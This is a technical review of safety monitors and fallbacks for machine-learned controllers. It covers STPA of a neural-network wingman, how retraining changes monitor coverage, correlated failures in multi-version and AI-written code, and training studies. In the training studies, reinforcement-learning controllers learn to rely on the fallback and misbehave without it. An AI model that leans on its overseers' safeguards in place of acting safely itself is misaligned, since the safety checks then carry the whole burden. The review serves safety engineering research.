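System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, starts with the accident and works back to its causes. The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or a failed mission. They then identify the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. For example, a car being too close to a wall to stop is a hazard, and brake failure is one possible cause of it.

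Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram with commands running down from each controller and feedback running up to it. Sometimes the diagram alone shows a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same part with no way to resolve the conflict.

The analysts then go through every command and ask when it would cause a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways, shown here for the fallback's braking in the car example:

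| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The fallback does not brake although the wall is near |
| Given when it does harm | The fallback brakes for a shadow with a lorry close behind |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts 0.6 seconds after the last safe moment |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The fallback returns control while the car is still rolling towards the wall |

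According to Leveson and Thomas, these four types are provably complete. The proof doesn't cover the circumstances in which they occur, so analysts still have to identify cases like the lorry themselves.

Under Leveson and Thomas's rule, an analyst must include the learned controller's late braking even if the fallback would catch it, because a safeguard may turn out to be inadequate in the situation at hand. The rule matters particularly for run-time assurance, where the question is whether the safeguard is adequate.

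For each unsafe command, the analysts look for causal scenarios. The controller may have broken down, its algorithm may be flawed, or another controller may have sent it a bad command. Its process model, the picture of the machine's state on which it bases its commands, may also be wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's software registered false signals from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In other scenarios, the command is correct but the machine carries it out late or not at all, as with the car's half-second takeover delay.

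Finally, the analysts turn each unsafe command and its causes into requirements. For the car, these would include that the fallback must reach full braking within a stated time and that the monitor must allow for that time. STPA would therefore have drawn attention to the delay, but somebody would still have had to calculate the 12 metres.

### A neural-network wingman

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) reports the first STPA of a neural-network controller under run-time assurance. A team led from the US Air Force Research Laboratory analysed a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash", in which a network trained by trial and error flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human. The wingman is either a Learjet or the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Both can imitate the handling of other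 aircraft, and both carry a safety pilot.

The team listed five losses and six hazards, and one of the losses was failing to achieve the mission's goals. An unnecessary takeover may hurt nobody, but it ends the test, so the team counted it as an unsafe control action. If they had listed only injury, damage and airspace violations, they would have had little reason to look for unnecessary takeovers.

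Their appendix lists 69 distinct unsafe control actions and 86 numbered requirements. In each group, 42 concern the link from the lead to the wingman, and many of these repeat the same wording for speed, acceleration, fuel and so on. The other 27 actions and 44 requirements cover seven of the 17 signals inside the wingman. The team calls the appendix work in progress. It has no table for the pilot's takeover command or for the filter's status messages to the pilot, although handovers depend on both.

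The team also changed the design after the analysis showed that it needed six more signals, including the network's status, the position of the switch and two feeds to the data recorder.

### Three protective layers at once

Three layers of run-time assurance watch the network simultaneously:

| Layer | Guards against | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Collision with the lead; leaving the permitted airspace | Alters the network's command as little as possible |
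| Envelope monitor | Excessive angle of attack, sideslip, speed, roll rate, load and similar | Cuts off the network and filter and gives the pilot control |
| Safety pilot | The filter's two dangers, plus the softer rules of formation flying | Takes over at the pilot's discretion |

Hobbs and colleagues give numbers only for the soft rules. Within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman's nose should be at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail, and the wingman should fly no higher than the lead so that the pilot can see it. Between 100 and 300 feet, the wingman should close in at less than 10 feet per second. It should also keep 50 feet away from the path the lead has flown in the last 60 seconds, because of the jet wash. A brief violation may be harmless, so the pilot decides when to step in. The study leaves the filter's minimum separation as a symbol, and the envelope monitor's limits depend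 on the aircraft.

Under the requirements, the filter must work throughout the envelope monitor's range and must stay within it while avoiding a collision. Suppose the wingman is closing on the lead at 20 m/s. It needs 10 metres to stop closing if it can slow its approach at 20 m/s², but 20 metres if the envelope monitor allows only 10 m/s². A filter that still waits until 10 metres can stay within the limit and hit the lead, or exceed the limit and lose control to the envelope monitor halfway through the manoeuvre. In the second case, the pilot has to take over an unfinished evasive manoeuvre a few metres from another aircraft.

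The filter must therefore intervene earlier than it would without the envelope monitor, and it will interrupt the network more often. Noise requires an even larger margin, because near a limit a noisy measurement alone can trigger the monitor. The team did not determine how large the margin should be or how hard it would be to add the envelope limits to the filter. Adding them as more barriers could leave the filter with no permitted command, as happened to the car between two others.

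The soft rules create conflicts between the filter and the pilot. Neither of the filter's two constraints keeps the wingman below the lead, so the filter may climb to avoid a collision, and the pilot may then lose sight of the lead. Under one requirement, the pilot must intervene if this lasts long enough for a collision to become possible. The pilot would then override a correctly working filter while unable to see the lead. The filter also has no model of jet wash and may steer through it to get away from the lead.

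Even the pilot's fitness depends on the other layers. The appendix describes a controller that stays within its safe boundaries but puts so much physical stress on the pilot that the pilot gives an unsafe command. An analyst who studied the controller and the pilot separately would probably miss this hazard.

### When the filter fails

Most faults end with the pilot in control. If the filter detects that it cannot correct the network's command, it signals an error. The switch automatically selects the pilot's command if it receives this error or receives nothing from the filter. A fault in the envelope monitor or the switch itself must also lead to pilot control. If only the network sends nothing, the filter continues with the network's last command or, if there has been none, holds the current manoeuvre.

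These defaults can hand control to the pilot too late. The filter may fail because it can find no safe command, and by then the pilot may have none either. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies STPA to AI systems in general, warns that commands with the wrong timing or duration could be especially hard to deal with where an AI acts faster than its human controller. The study covers only the test, in which the piloted wingman stands in for an uncrewed aircraft. The uncrewed aircraft will have no pilot on board, so the same defaults would need a ground pilot or another automatic controller to take over.

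A filter that computes a wrong but plausible command raises no alarm. For this case the team require duplicate computation "and / or" plausibility checks "and / or" a pilot who is ready to take control, so a designer could meet the requirement with the pilot alone.

### Starting points and moving fences

A filter can keep the wingman inside the safe set only if the wingman starts there. The crew might activate the system when the wingman is too close to the lead or the edge of the permitted airspace, or turn the filter off and then on again when the wingman is already too close. The team therefore require a check before activation. They debated putting it in the filter, but chose the crew's interface so that the crew would learn of a problem before the settings reached the filter.

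The crew also need to change the geofence, the boundary of the permitted airspace, during the flight as conditions on the test range change. An aircraft at 200 m/s that can accelerate sideways at up to 20 m/s² has a minimum turning radius of $200^2/20 = 2{,}000$ metres. If the crew enter a new boundary 1,500 metres straight ahead, the aircraft cannot turn in time, even though it was safe a moment earlier and the filter has worked correctly. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the crew will change the geofence only while the safety pilot is flying. If that isn't feasible, the system must alert the pilot immediately.

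### From an old position report to a wrong manoeuvre

Entries from three appendix tables together trace an error from the lead's sensors to the wingman's filter. The lead sends the wingman reports of its position, velocity and attitude. If its sensors update at different rates, a report can combine a current velocity with an old position.

Suppose both aircraft fly at 150 m/s, with the wingman 30 metres behind the lead, and the lead's reported position is 0.2 seconds old. The lead has flown 30 metres in that time, so the report places it where the wingman is now. The wingman passes the report to both the network and the filter. The filter calculates a separation of zero and orders an evasive manoeuvre, even though the formation is safe. If the manoeuvre is violent enough, the envelope monitor ends the test.

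The team's requirements address each link in this chain. The lead must sample all parts of a report at the same instant, the wingman must tolerate small delays, and the wingman's components must share a clock. The filter must compare its inputs with earlier ones and with the aircraft's limits. That comparison would catch a sudden jump but could miss a constant delay, because a position that is always 0.2 seconds old still moves smoothly and at a realistic speed. The safety pilot can look out of the window and see where the lead is, but has to do so before the filter reacts.

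### Hazard analyses of other learned systems

Hobbs and colleagues analysed the links around a network they had not yet trained. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) examines a trained network with no fallback. The network flies a simulated delivery drone and turns sensor readings directly into commands, so it has no internal modules to draw in a control structure. Senczyszyn's team instead divided the mission into phases and disturbed the drone in each one.

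In the obstacle-avoidance phase, the drone succeeded in every run without wind, in 95% at a wind speed of 4.5 m/s, in 55% at 9 m/s and in 40% at 18 m/s. Even without wind, it came closer to a tree than the 0.25-metre minimum. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed most failures to avoidance commands of the wrong strength, and concluded that the drone was safe in winds up to 4.5 m/s with obstacles like those in training.

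A monitor could use such a limit to trigger the handover, which is one of the proposed uses. But each scenario had only 20 flights, and a drone that fails one flight in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12% of the time. The handover would also need a fallback that can handle stronger wind than the network can.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends repeating STPA after adding safeguards, because a safeguard can also issue unsafe commands. For example, an output check can suppress correct answers. Similarly, a fallback can interrupt a learned controller that was about to brake. The wingman team included all three layers in its analysis from the start. Repeating that analysis with one layer removed would show which unsafe actions the layer introduces.

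Safeguards can also become outdated. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), an STPA of advanced general-purpose AI, lists eight hazards, one of which is safeguards that do not match the deployed model's capabilities. The car can develop the same mismatch if its learned controller accelerates harder after retraining but the monitor keeps its old threshold.

### How far to trust the results

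Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. Sulaman and colleagues, however, found that FMEA and STPA gave similar results on their collision avoidance system. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA, but compares it with functional hazard analysis rather than FMEA. STPA's procedure is a stronger reason to use it here than the number of scenarios it finds, because the procedure makes analysts consider commands that are correct in themselves but come at the wrong time. A careful FMEA team could also list "intervenes too late" as a failure mode of the monitor, but they would have to think of it themselves.

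The results depend on who does the analysis. Hulme and Stanton's *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* had 30 experts apply three methods for investigating accidents, including one based on the same theory as STPA. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three, though different analysts agreed more when using the STPA-related method than with the other two. A second team might therefore produce a noticeably different list for the wingman.

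Many of the wingman requirements are also too vague to test. For example, the wingman must have "reasonable tolerance for small delays". The team left the acceptable rates of missed and unnecessary interventions to be set in the design phase. They excluded night flights, bad weather and hostile action. They also assumed that a pilot or the ground crew would notice any condition outside the plan, so the analysis largely omits failures that nobody notices.

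STPA assigns no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas reject the usual failure probabilities for software and people because neither fails at random the way worn metal does. The wingman team's list therefore doesn't rank the 69 unsafe actions by likelihood. It also can't be used to determine whether the third layer prevents more accidents than it causes, which depends largely on how often the layers fail together.

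## Whether the two controllers fail independently

Hazard analysis lists ways the combination could fail but doesn't estimate how often it will. Engineers would like to estimate the accident rate by testing the learned controller and its safeguards separately and multiplying the two results. The product is correct only if the safeguards work equally well with every version of the learned controller.

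### Multiplying two test results

The argument for testing separately has four steps:

1. An accident happens when the learned controller creates a hazard and the monitor and fallback fail to resolve it.
2. The accident rate $A$ therefore equals the hazard rate $H$ times the share of hazards that the monitor and fallback miss, so $A = H(1 - C)$, where $C$ is the coverage.
3. The monitor and fallback stay the same, so engineers have to measure $C$ only once.
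4. After each retraining, they measure $H$ again and multiply it by the old value of $1 - C$.

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes, and calls illusory, the reasoning that engineers can save a great deal of testing by measuring the failure rates of a learned controller and its safeguards separately and multiplying them. Suppose a car is allowed one accident per million kilometres. Its controller creates a hazard every 1,000 kilometres, and its safeguards resolve 99.9% of these hazards. Engineers would see about ten hazards in 10,000 kilometres of driving and about ten misses in 10,000 simulated hazards, but they would have to drive the complete car ten million kilometres to see ten accidents.

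Step 1 leaves out accidents that the safeguards cause themselves, for instance by braking hard in front of a lorry. Apart from that, step 2 is true by definition for one controller in one environment. The serious mistake is in step 3. Coverage is an average over the hazards that occur, and which hazards occur depends on the learned controller. If a share $s_i$ of the hazards is of type $i$, and the safeguards resolve a share $c_i$ of that type, then

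$$C = \sum_i s_i c_i.$$

Retraining can leave every $c_i$ unchanged and still change $C$ through the shares $s_i$.

For example, let the safeguards catch 95% of easy hazards and 20% of hard ones, and let two versions of the learned controller drive the same distance:

| | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Accidents without safeguards | Accidents with safeguards | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 4.5 + 8 = 12.5 | 87.5% |
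| Version 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.5 + 16 = 16.5 | 45% |

Version 2 is much safer on its own, but the complete car has more accidents with it. An engineer who multiplied its 30 hazards by the old miss rate of 12.5% would expect 3.75 accidents, less than a quarter of the true number.

The accidents increase because version 2 creates twice as many hard hazards. It might have stopped drifting out of its lane, which the safeguards correct easily, and started overtaking. If it had created only 10 hard hazards, the car would have had 8.5 accidents, fewer than with version 1. Coverage would still have fallen, to 57.5%, and the prediction of 2.5 accidents would still have been far too low. If coverage of each hazard type stays the same, retraining can make the complete car more dangerous only by making some type more frequent, but the prediction is too optimistic whenever overall coverage falls.

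Engineers can partly repair the argument by measuring coverage for each type of hazard and recounting the hazards of each type for every new version. The types must be narrow enough that coverage within each one doesn't depend on the controller, and somebody has to think of the hard types. A cruder repair is to apply the lowest coverage, 20%, to every hazard. This gives an upper limit of 24 accidents for version 2, which is close to the actual number, but 80 for version 1, which is far above the actual 12.5.

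### Five stages of training

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained a neural network by trial and error to drive a car through a city, and saved it at five successive stages of training, C1 to C5. Their monitor, which used no machine learning, located objects with a simulated laser scanner that the controller did not use, and estimated each object's relative speed from two successive scans. When the car came too close to an object to brake comfortably in time, the monitor triggered emergency braking.

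Each controller drove the same 2,400 scenarios, one for every combination of 150 trips, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The lightest traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other three doubled the number of pedestrians, vehicles, or both.

The controller first drove each scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived, while the simulator recorded its actions. The team then replayed the same actions with the monitor running. If they had simply let the car drive again, an early false alarm might have slowed it down so that it never met the original hazard. In the replay, the monitor could apply the brakes only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Coverage was the share of recorded crashes that it prevented. The crash rates in the table are per kilometre:

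| Traffic | Measure | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | Crashes without monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| | Coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| | Crashes with monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| More pedestrians | Crashes without monitor | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| | Crashes with monitor | 0.257 | 0.130 | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.147 |
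| More vehicles | Crashes without monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| | Coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| | Crashes with monitor | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |
| More of both | Crashes without monitor | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 74% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| | Crashes with monitor | 0.262 | 0.192 | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, C5 was the safest controller without the monitor, but C2 was the safest with it. The difference was largest in heavier traffic, where C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor but 18% more often with it. There, C5 had fewer crashes that the monitor could prevent (0.31 per kilometre, against 0.52 for C2) but more that it could not (0.20, against 0.17). An engineer who combined C5's crash rate with C2's coverage would underestimate the car's accident rate by 39%, averaged over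 all traffic levels.

More training did not always reduce coverage. From C1 to C2, the crash rate in the lightest traffic almost halved while coverage stayed at 76%. The difference between C2 and C5 in the lightest traffic could come from rounding alone. Rounding cannot explain the reversal at the other three traffic levels, but Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals and followed only one network through its training, so another training run might show a different pattern. They explain the fall in coverage by suggesting that C5's remaining hazards were harder for the monitor. This is plausible, but they do not break the crashes down by type, and their only evidence is the fall itself.

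The set-up also meant the monitor could only help, because false alarms had no effect on the car. With more vehicles, C5's monitor raised a false alarm in 0.8% of time steps, which at ten steps a second is one every 12.5 seconds on average. Some of these alarms were probably justified but early, since the team counted every alarm before the last two seconds as false. Still, a car that braked hard at each of them would be useless, and other cars might run into it. Terrosi and colleagues point out that a better controller could therefore make the car less safe in another way, by learning bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that trigger risky emergency braking.

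Even C5 crashed every two to three kilometres without the monitor, so the results are a poor guide to commercial cars. Terrosi and colleagues present them only as proof that the effect exists, and conclude that engineers must reassess the whole combination after every retraining. They proposed repeating the study with better controllers, several training runs and a monitor that can cause accidents, but do not seem to have published such a follow-up.

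### When the same situations are hard for both

Coverage is also low if the situations that defeat the learned controller tend to defeat the fallback. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the standard formula for two controllers $A$ and $B$ that fail in shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of all situations:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

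Here $\theta_A(x)$ is the probability that a controller developed in the same way as $A$ fails in situation $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ is the same for $B$. The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be difficult for both.

Suppose that 1% of situations involve dense fog, and that each controller fails only in dense fog, 10% of the time and independently of the other. Each then fails in one situation in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all situations, both would fail in one situation in a million. Instead, both fail in 1% × 10% × 10% of situations, or one in 10,000. The fallback works in 99.9% of all situations, but its coverage, the share of the machine-learning controller's failures in which it works, is 90%.

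The covariance can also be negative if each controller is strong where the other is weak. Terrosi and colleagues similarly attribute C2's good results to a match between the controller's errors and those the monitor could correct.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence used ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the program with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then all of them ran the same million random tests.

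Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded in 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. On two tests, eight programs failed. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is wrong when numerical precision is limited. Others had overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all occurred at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

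Their tables also show how strongly coverage depends on the main program. Take program 3, which failed 2,297 times, as the backup, and assume an ideal switch that calls on it whenever the main program is wrong:

| Main program | Failures alone | Failures shared with program 3 | Coverage by program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9,656 | 52 | 99.5% |
| 20 | 936 | 325 | 65% |
| 25 | 97 | 94 | 3% |

Of the 27 programs, program 22 failed most often, and program 25 failed a hundredth as often. Yet replacing program 22 with program 25 would increase the pair's failures from 52 to 94. This is the same reversal as between C2 and C5, but in handwritten programs.

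Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem, and most of their programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misrepresented it. They had concluded only that the gain from using several versions may be smaller than if the versions failed independently, not that using several versions is useless.

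AI-written programs fail together too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, against 115 expected. Many computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different language often made no difference. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs sometimes failed, 81 had both programs fail on exactly the same tests.

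When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures dropped from 387 to 131, but one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419. Voting protects well against one unusually bad program but hardly at all against a mistake that the programs share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three versions gave 43% of the improvement expected if the versions had failed independently. When the same model wrote all three versions, the figure was below 30%, which is a reason not to have one model write both the monitor and the fallback.

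All these programs had to do the same job, but a fallback has an easier job than the learned controller. It can therefore be much simpler, perhaps simple enough never to fail.

### A fallback that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea from the protection system of the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, in which either of two systems could shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

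Instead of asking how often the second system fails, Littlewood and Rushby ask how likely it is that it can fail at all. Let $p_A$ again be the probability that the first system fails in a random situation. Now let $q_B$ be the probability that the second is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A\,q_B.$$

Both systems can fail together only if the first fails and the second is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect second system fails whenever the first one does. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the first system fails and $q_B$ the probability that the second is imperfect. Whether the second system is imperfect does not vary from one situation to the next, so if $p_A$ and $q_B$ are known, a failure of the first system in a particular situation does not change the probability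 that the second is imperfect. The probability that both fail is therefore at most $p_A q_B$, with no covariance term.

The argument for separate testing would hold if engineers knew the probability that the monitor and fallback are perfect. A perfect monitor and fallback resolve every type of hazard, so it doesn't matter which types the learned controller creates. If the probability that they are imperfect is 1%, engineers can multiply the hazard rate of each new version of the learned controller by 0.01 without measuring coverage again.

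But a single failure disproves perfection, so $q_B$ becomes 1 and the formula shows only that the combination is no worse than the learned controller alone. The method therefore cannot help with the monitor of Terrosi and colleagues, which missed about a quarter of the crashes even at its best. Nor does it suit the car that intervenes 52 metres from the wall, because its learned controller may accelerate during the takeover. A better candidate is a switch that keeps the machine inside a proven recoverable set, provided that the proof covers every possible command, the real delays and sensor errors.

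Engineers also never know the two probabilities exactly, and their doubts about them can be linked. If the learned controller fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the same misunderstanding may have affected the fallback. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability $r$ for causes common to both:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le r + (1 - r)\,p_A\,q_B.$$

They consider $r = 10^{-5}$, $p_A = 10^{-3}$ and $q_B = 10^{-2}$ plausible, which makes the total, $r + p_A q_B$, about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. If engineers improve both systems until $p_A$ and $q_B$ are $10^{-4}$, the product $p_A q_B$ falls to $10^{-8}$, but the total remains just above $10^{-5}$. After that, only work on common causes can noticeably lower the calculated risk.

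Littlewood and Rushby also describe a rule that doesn't need $r$, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An engineer who is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% sure of the same for $q_B$ can be 85% sure that the combination fails less than once in $10^8$ situations. A 15% doubt is large for such a system, though. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later returned to the problem of linked doubts in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, where the second system is only "quasi-perfect".

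Testing cannot determine how small $r$ is. Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. To confirm that two controllers fail together only once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run both for billions of hours, which testing them separately was supposed to avoid. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but add that tests can support modest confidence in independence and can reveal signs of dependence.

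A monitor can be perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense and still do harm if the quantity it measures is a poor sign of danger. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover their Airbus A300 from a series of stalls. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as evidence of a faulty data connection. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, as specified, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while.

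### Ariane 501

An identical backup offers no protection against a design fault. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It had two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996), they had identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was on "hot" standby, and the on-board computer would switch to the standby if the active one failed. The European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, *Ariane 501* (1996), states that the rocket behaved normally for 36 seconds, until both systems failed simultaneously.

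The software came from Ariane 4. According to BTW Media's account of the Board's findings, a number related to the rocket's horizontal motion exceeded 32,767, the largest value that fits in the 16-bit format to which the software converted it. Each unit was specified to shut down its processor after such an error, and the two did so about one data cycle apart. The function that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had left the new rocket's trajectory out of the specification and had tested the system with simulated outputs in place of the real units.

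The standby unit could have covered a broken circuit in the active one, but it gave no protection against this error. The rocket would have crashed with a single unit too, so the pairing did not cause the failure. A Simplex fallback with different software would probably not have had the same overflow, but it can still share other things with the learned controller, such as a reused library, a processor or a wrong assumption about operating conditions.

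Two different systems can still fail together because of a fault in the logic that connects them. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005, although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and whichever was judged healthier was in charge. The one in charge computed the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer was programmed to disregard its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. The fuel control and the warning both failed because a computer that could not send commands was still counted as healthy.

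### Monitors with the same blind spots

A monitor often relies on the learned controller's perception of its surroundings. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, the monitor also lacks that information and approves a command that steers the car at them. Bloomfield and Rushby find this weakness in several proposed safety layers for self-driving cars, including one that checks planned paths against Chinese traffic laws. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, notes that traditional monitors are often built on the assumption that perception is reliable.

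For this case too, Littlewood and Rushby give an upper limit on the rate of undetected failures, $M + F_A\,q_B$, where $M$ is the failure rate of the shared parts and $F_A$ the rate of the controller's other failures. Suppose a learned controller creates one hazard per 1,000 hours, the monitor uses the same camera, and a tenth of the hazards occur because that camera misses an obstacle. With $q_B = 0.001$, the limit is practically equal to $M$, one accident per 10,000 hours, and coverage is 90%. If retraining then removes nine tenths of the other failures, coverage falls to 47% and the accident rate hardly changes. A better monitor would not make the car noticeably safer either, as long as it shares the controller's camera.

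Separate sensors help the two controllers fail independently, but simple sensors provide too little information. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser scanner alone can't tell them apart, so the car would have to stop for everything. A camera could, but only with another neural network, which may make errors on the same scenes as the first. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, some situations are inherently hard to interpret, and engineers keep finding new ones however many they have already collected.

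They suggest a compromise, a second perception system that doesn't classify objects but draws a generous safety zone around each one. The car then has two pictures of its surroundings, and the monitor may raise a false alarm when they disagree. Merging the pictures, or letting the channels exchange perception data, can introduce new errors. Separate sensors also don't make the monitor's coverage independent of the learned controller. Terrosi and colleagues gave their monitor its own laser scanner, and the monitor's coverage still fell.

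Bloomfield and Rushby would give imperfect layers a more modest role, placing a second layer with its own neural network between the learned controller and a simple, verified emergency brake. This layer does not have to fail independently, because it is only meant to make the brake's abrupt interventions rare. But it will remove the hazards it can handle, and those that still reach the brake may also be the hardest for the brake to handle. Engineers therefore have to measure the brake's coverage with the other layers in place.

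## Simulation experiments on learning, switching and shared information

In the probability models, the learned controller and its safeguards are separate, finished parts. But engineers may train the learned controller while the fallback is active, pass control back and forth between the two during a run, or let them exchange information. In a simulator, researchers can run the same task thousands of times with and without the fallback and measure what changes.

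### Learning to dock with a fallback

A controller that learns by trial and error would damage many real machines before it became useful, which is a reason to leave the fallback on during training. To test how this affects learning and performance, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers, ten in each of 88 configurations. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The configurations differed in the learning algorithm, in the safeguard (a Simplex switch or a safety filter, with an explicit or implicit recoverable set) and in what the training data recorded when the safeguard intervened. After training, every controller performed its task 100 times with the safeguard and 100 times without.

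The spacecraft starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres from its target, and docks if it comes within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. Arriving faster counts as a crash. The safeguard enforces a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches, from about 0.5 m/s at 150 metres. With the published constants, the limit is still 0.24 m/s at 20 metres, so a craft travelling exactly at the limit arrives too fast to dock. The training reward is 0.0125 points per metre of progress, plus 1 for docking and minus 1 for crashing, going out of bounds or taking too long.

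The table shows the results in two dimensions with a Simplex switch and an implicit recoverable set. The algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which learns only from the commands of the current network.

| Training | Docked, fallback on | Docked, fallback off | Steps that broke a limit, fallback off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 of 321 |
| No fallback, penalty for speeding | 91% | 93% | 1 of 697 |
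| Fallback, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 of 176 |
| Fallback, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 of 415 |
| Fallback, its commands recorded as the network's own | 2% | 0% | 90 of 133 |

Hamilton and colleagues call a controller dependent if it needs the fallback to perform safely and successfully. The controllers that trained with the fallback and no penalty, which fell from 92% to 34%, clearly fit this description because of the training signal they received. Suppose the craft is at the speed limit and the network commands more thrust. The fallback brakes instead, and the training algorithm attributes the safe outcome to the network's command. Any other excessive command would have had the same outcome, so nothing in the data would teach the network to brake. The algorithm also weights early rewards more heavily than late ones, which favors speed.

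But the drop from 92% to 34% doesn't prove that the fallback taught the controllers to speed. Controllers that had never trained with a fallback also dropped, from 73% to 27%. Neither group was penalized for speeding, so these controllers flew fast too and benefited when something slowed them down. Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can form only if a controller trains with the safeguard, but by their own test these controllers are also dependent. A better comparison is between the two groups flying alone, where the group that had trained with the fallback did slightly better.

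Chance also affects the results considerably. The configuration with a speeding penalty and no fallback appears four times in the two-dimensional experiments, once beside each type of safeguard. The training should have been the same each time, but the controllers docked on their own in 68%, 69%, 76% and 93% of runs. A difference of 20 percentage points between two groups may therefore be due to chance.

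### Why most pendulum controllers did not become dependent

The pendulum has to stay within one radian of upright, and the reward falls as it tilts. A network that maximises this reward stays far from the limit anyway, so the fallback has almost nothing to correct. In docking, by contrast, the reward for progress pushes the network towards the speed limit.

Seven of the eight pendulum groups performed almost equally well with and without the fallback. In one of these seven, the published mean and spread are consistent with a single fall in 1,000 tests. The eighth was a PPO group whose training data recorded the fallback's commands as the network's own. With the fallback, these controllers kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps, but the fallback intervened 28 times per run. Without it, they failed after 65 steps on average. This is the study's clearest evidence that controllers learned to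 depend on the fallback, because controllers trained without it balanced the pendulum either way.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, found the same problem with a pendulum on a cart. When they replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and trained on the replacement, the finished controllers issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests, after about 15 of 500 steps. A network trained only on the replacements never learns that its own command was wrong. When they instead penalised the network's own command and ended the run safely, the finished controllers issued no unrecoverable commands. Both learning algorithms they tried gave the same result.

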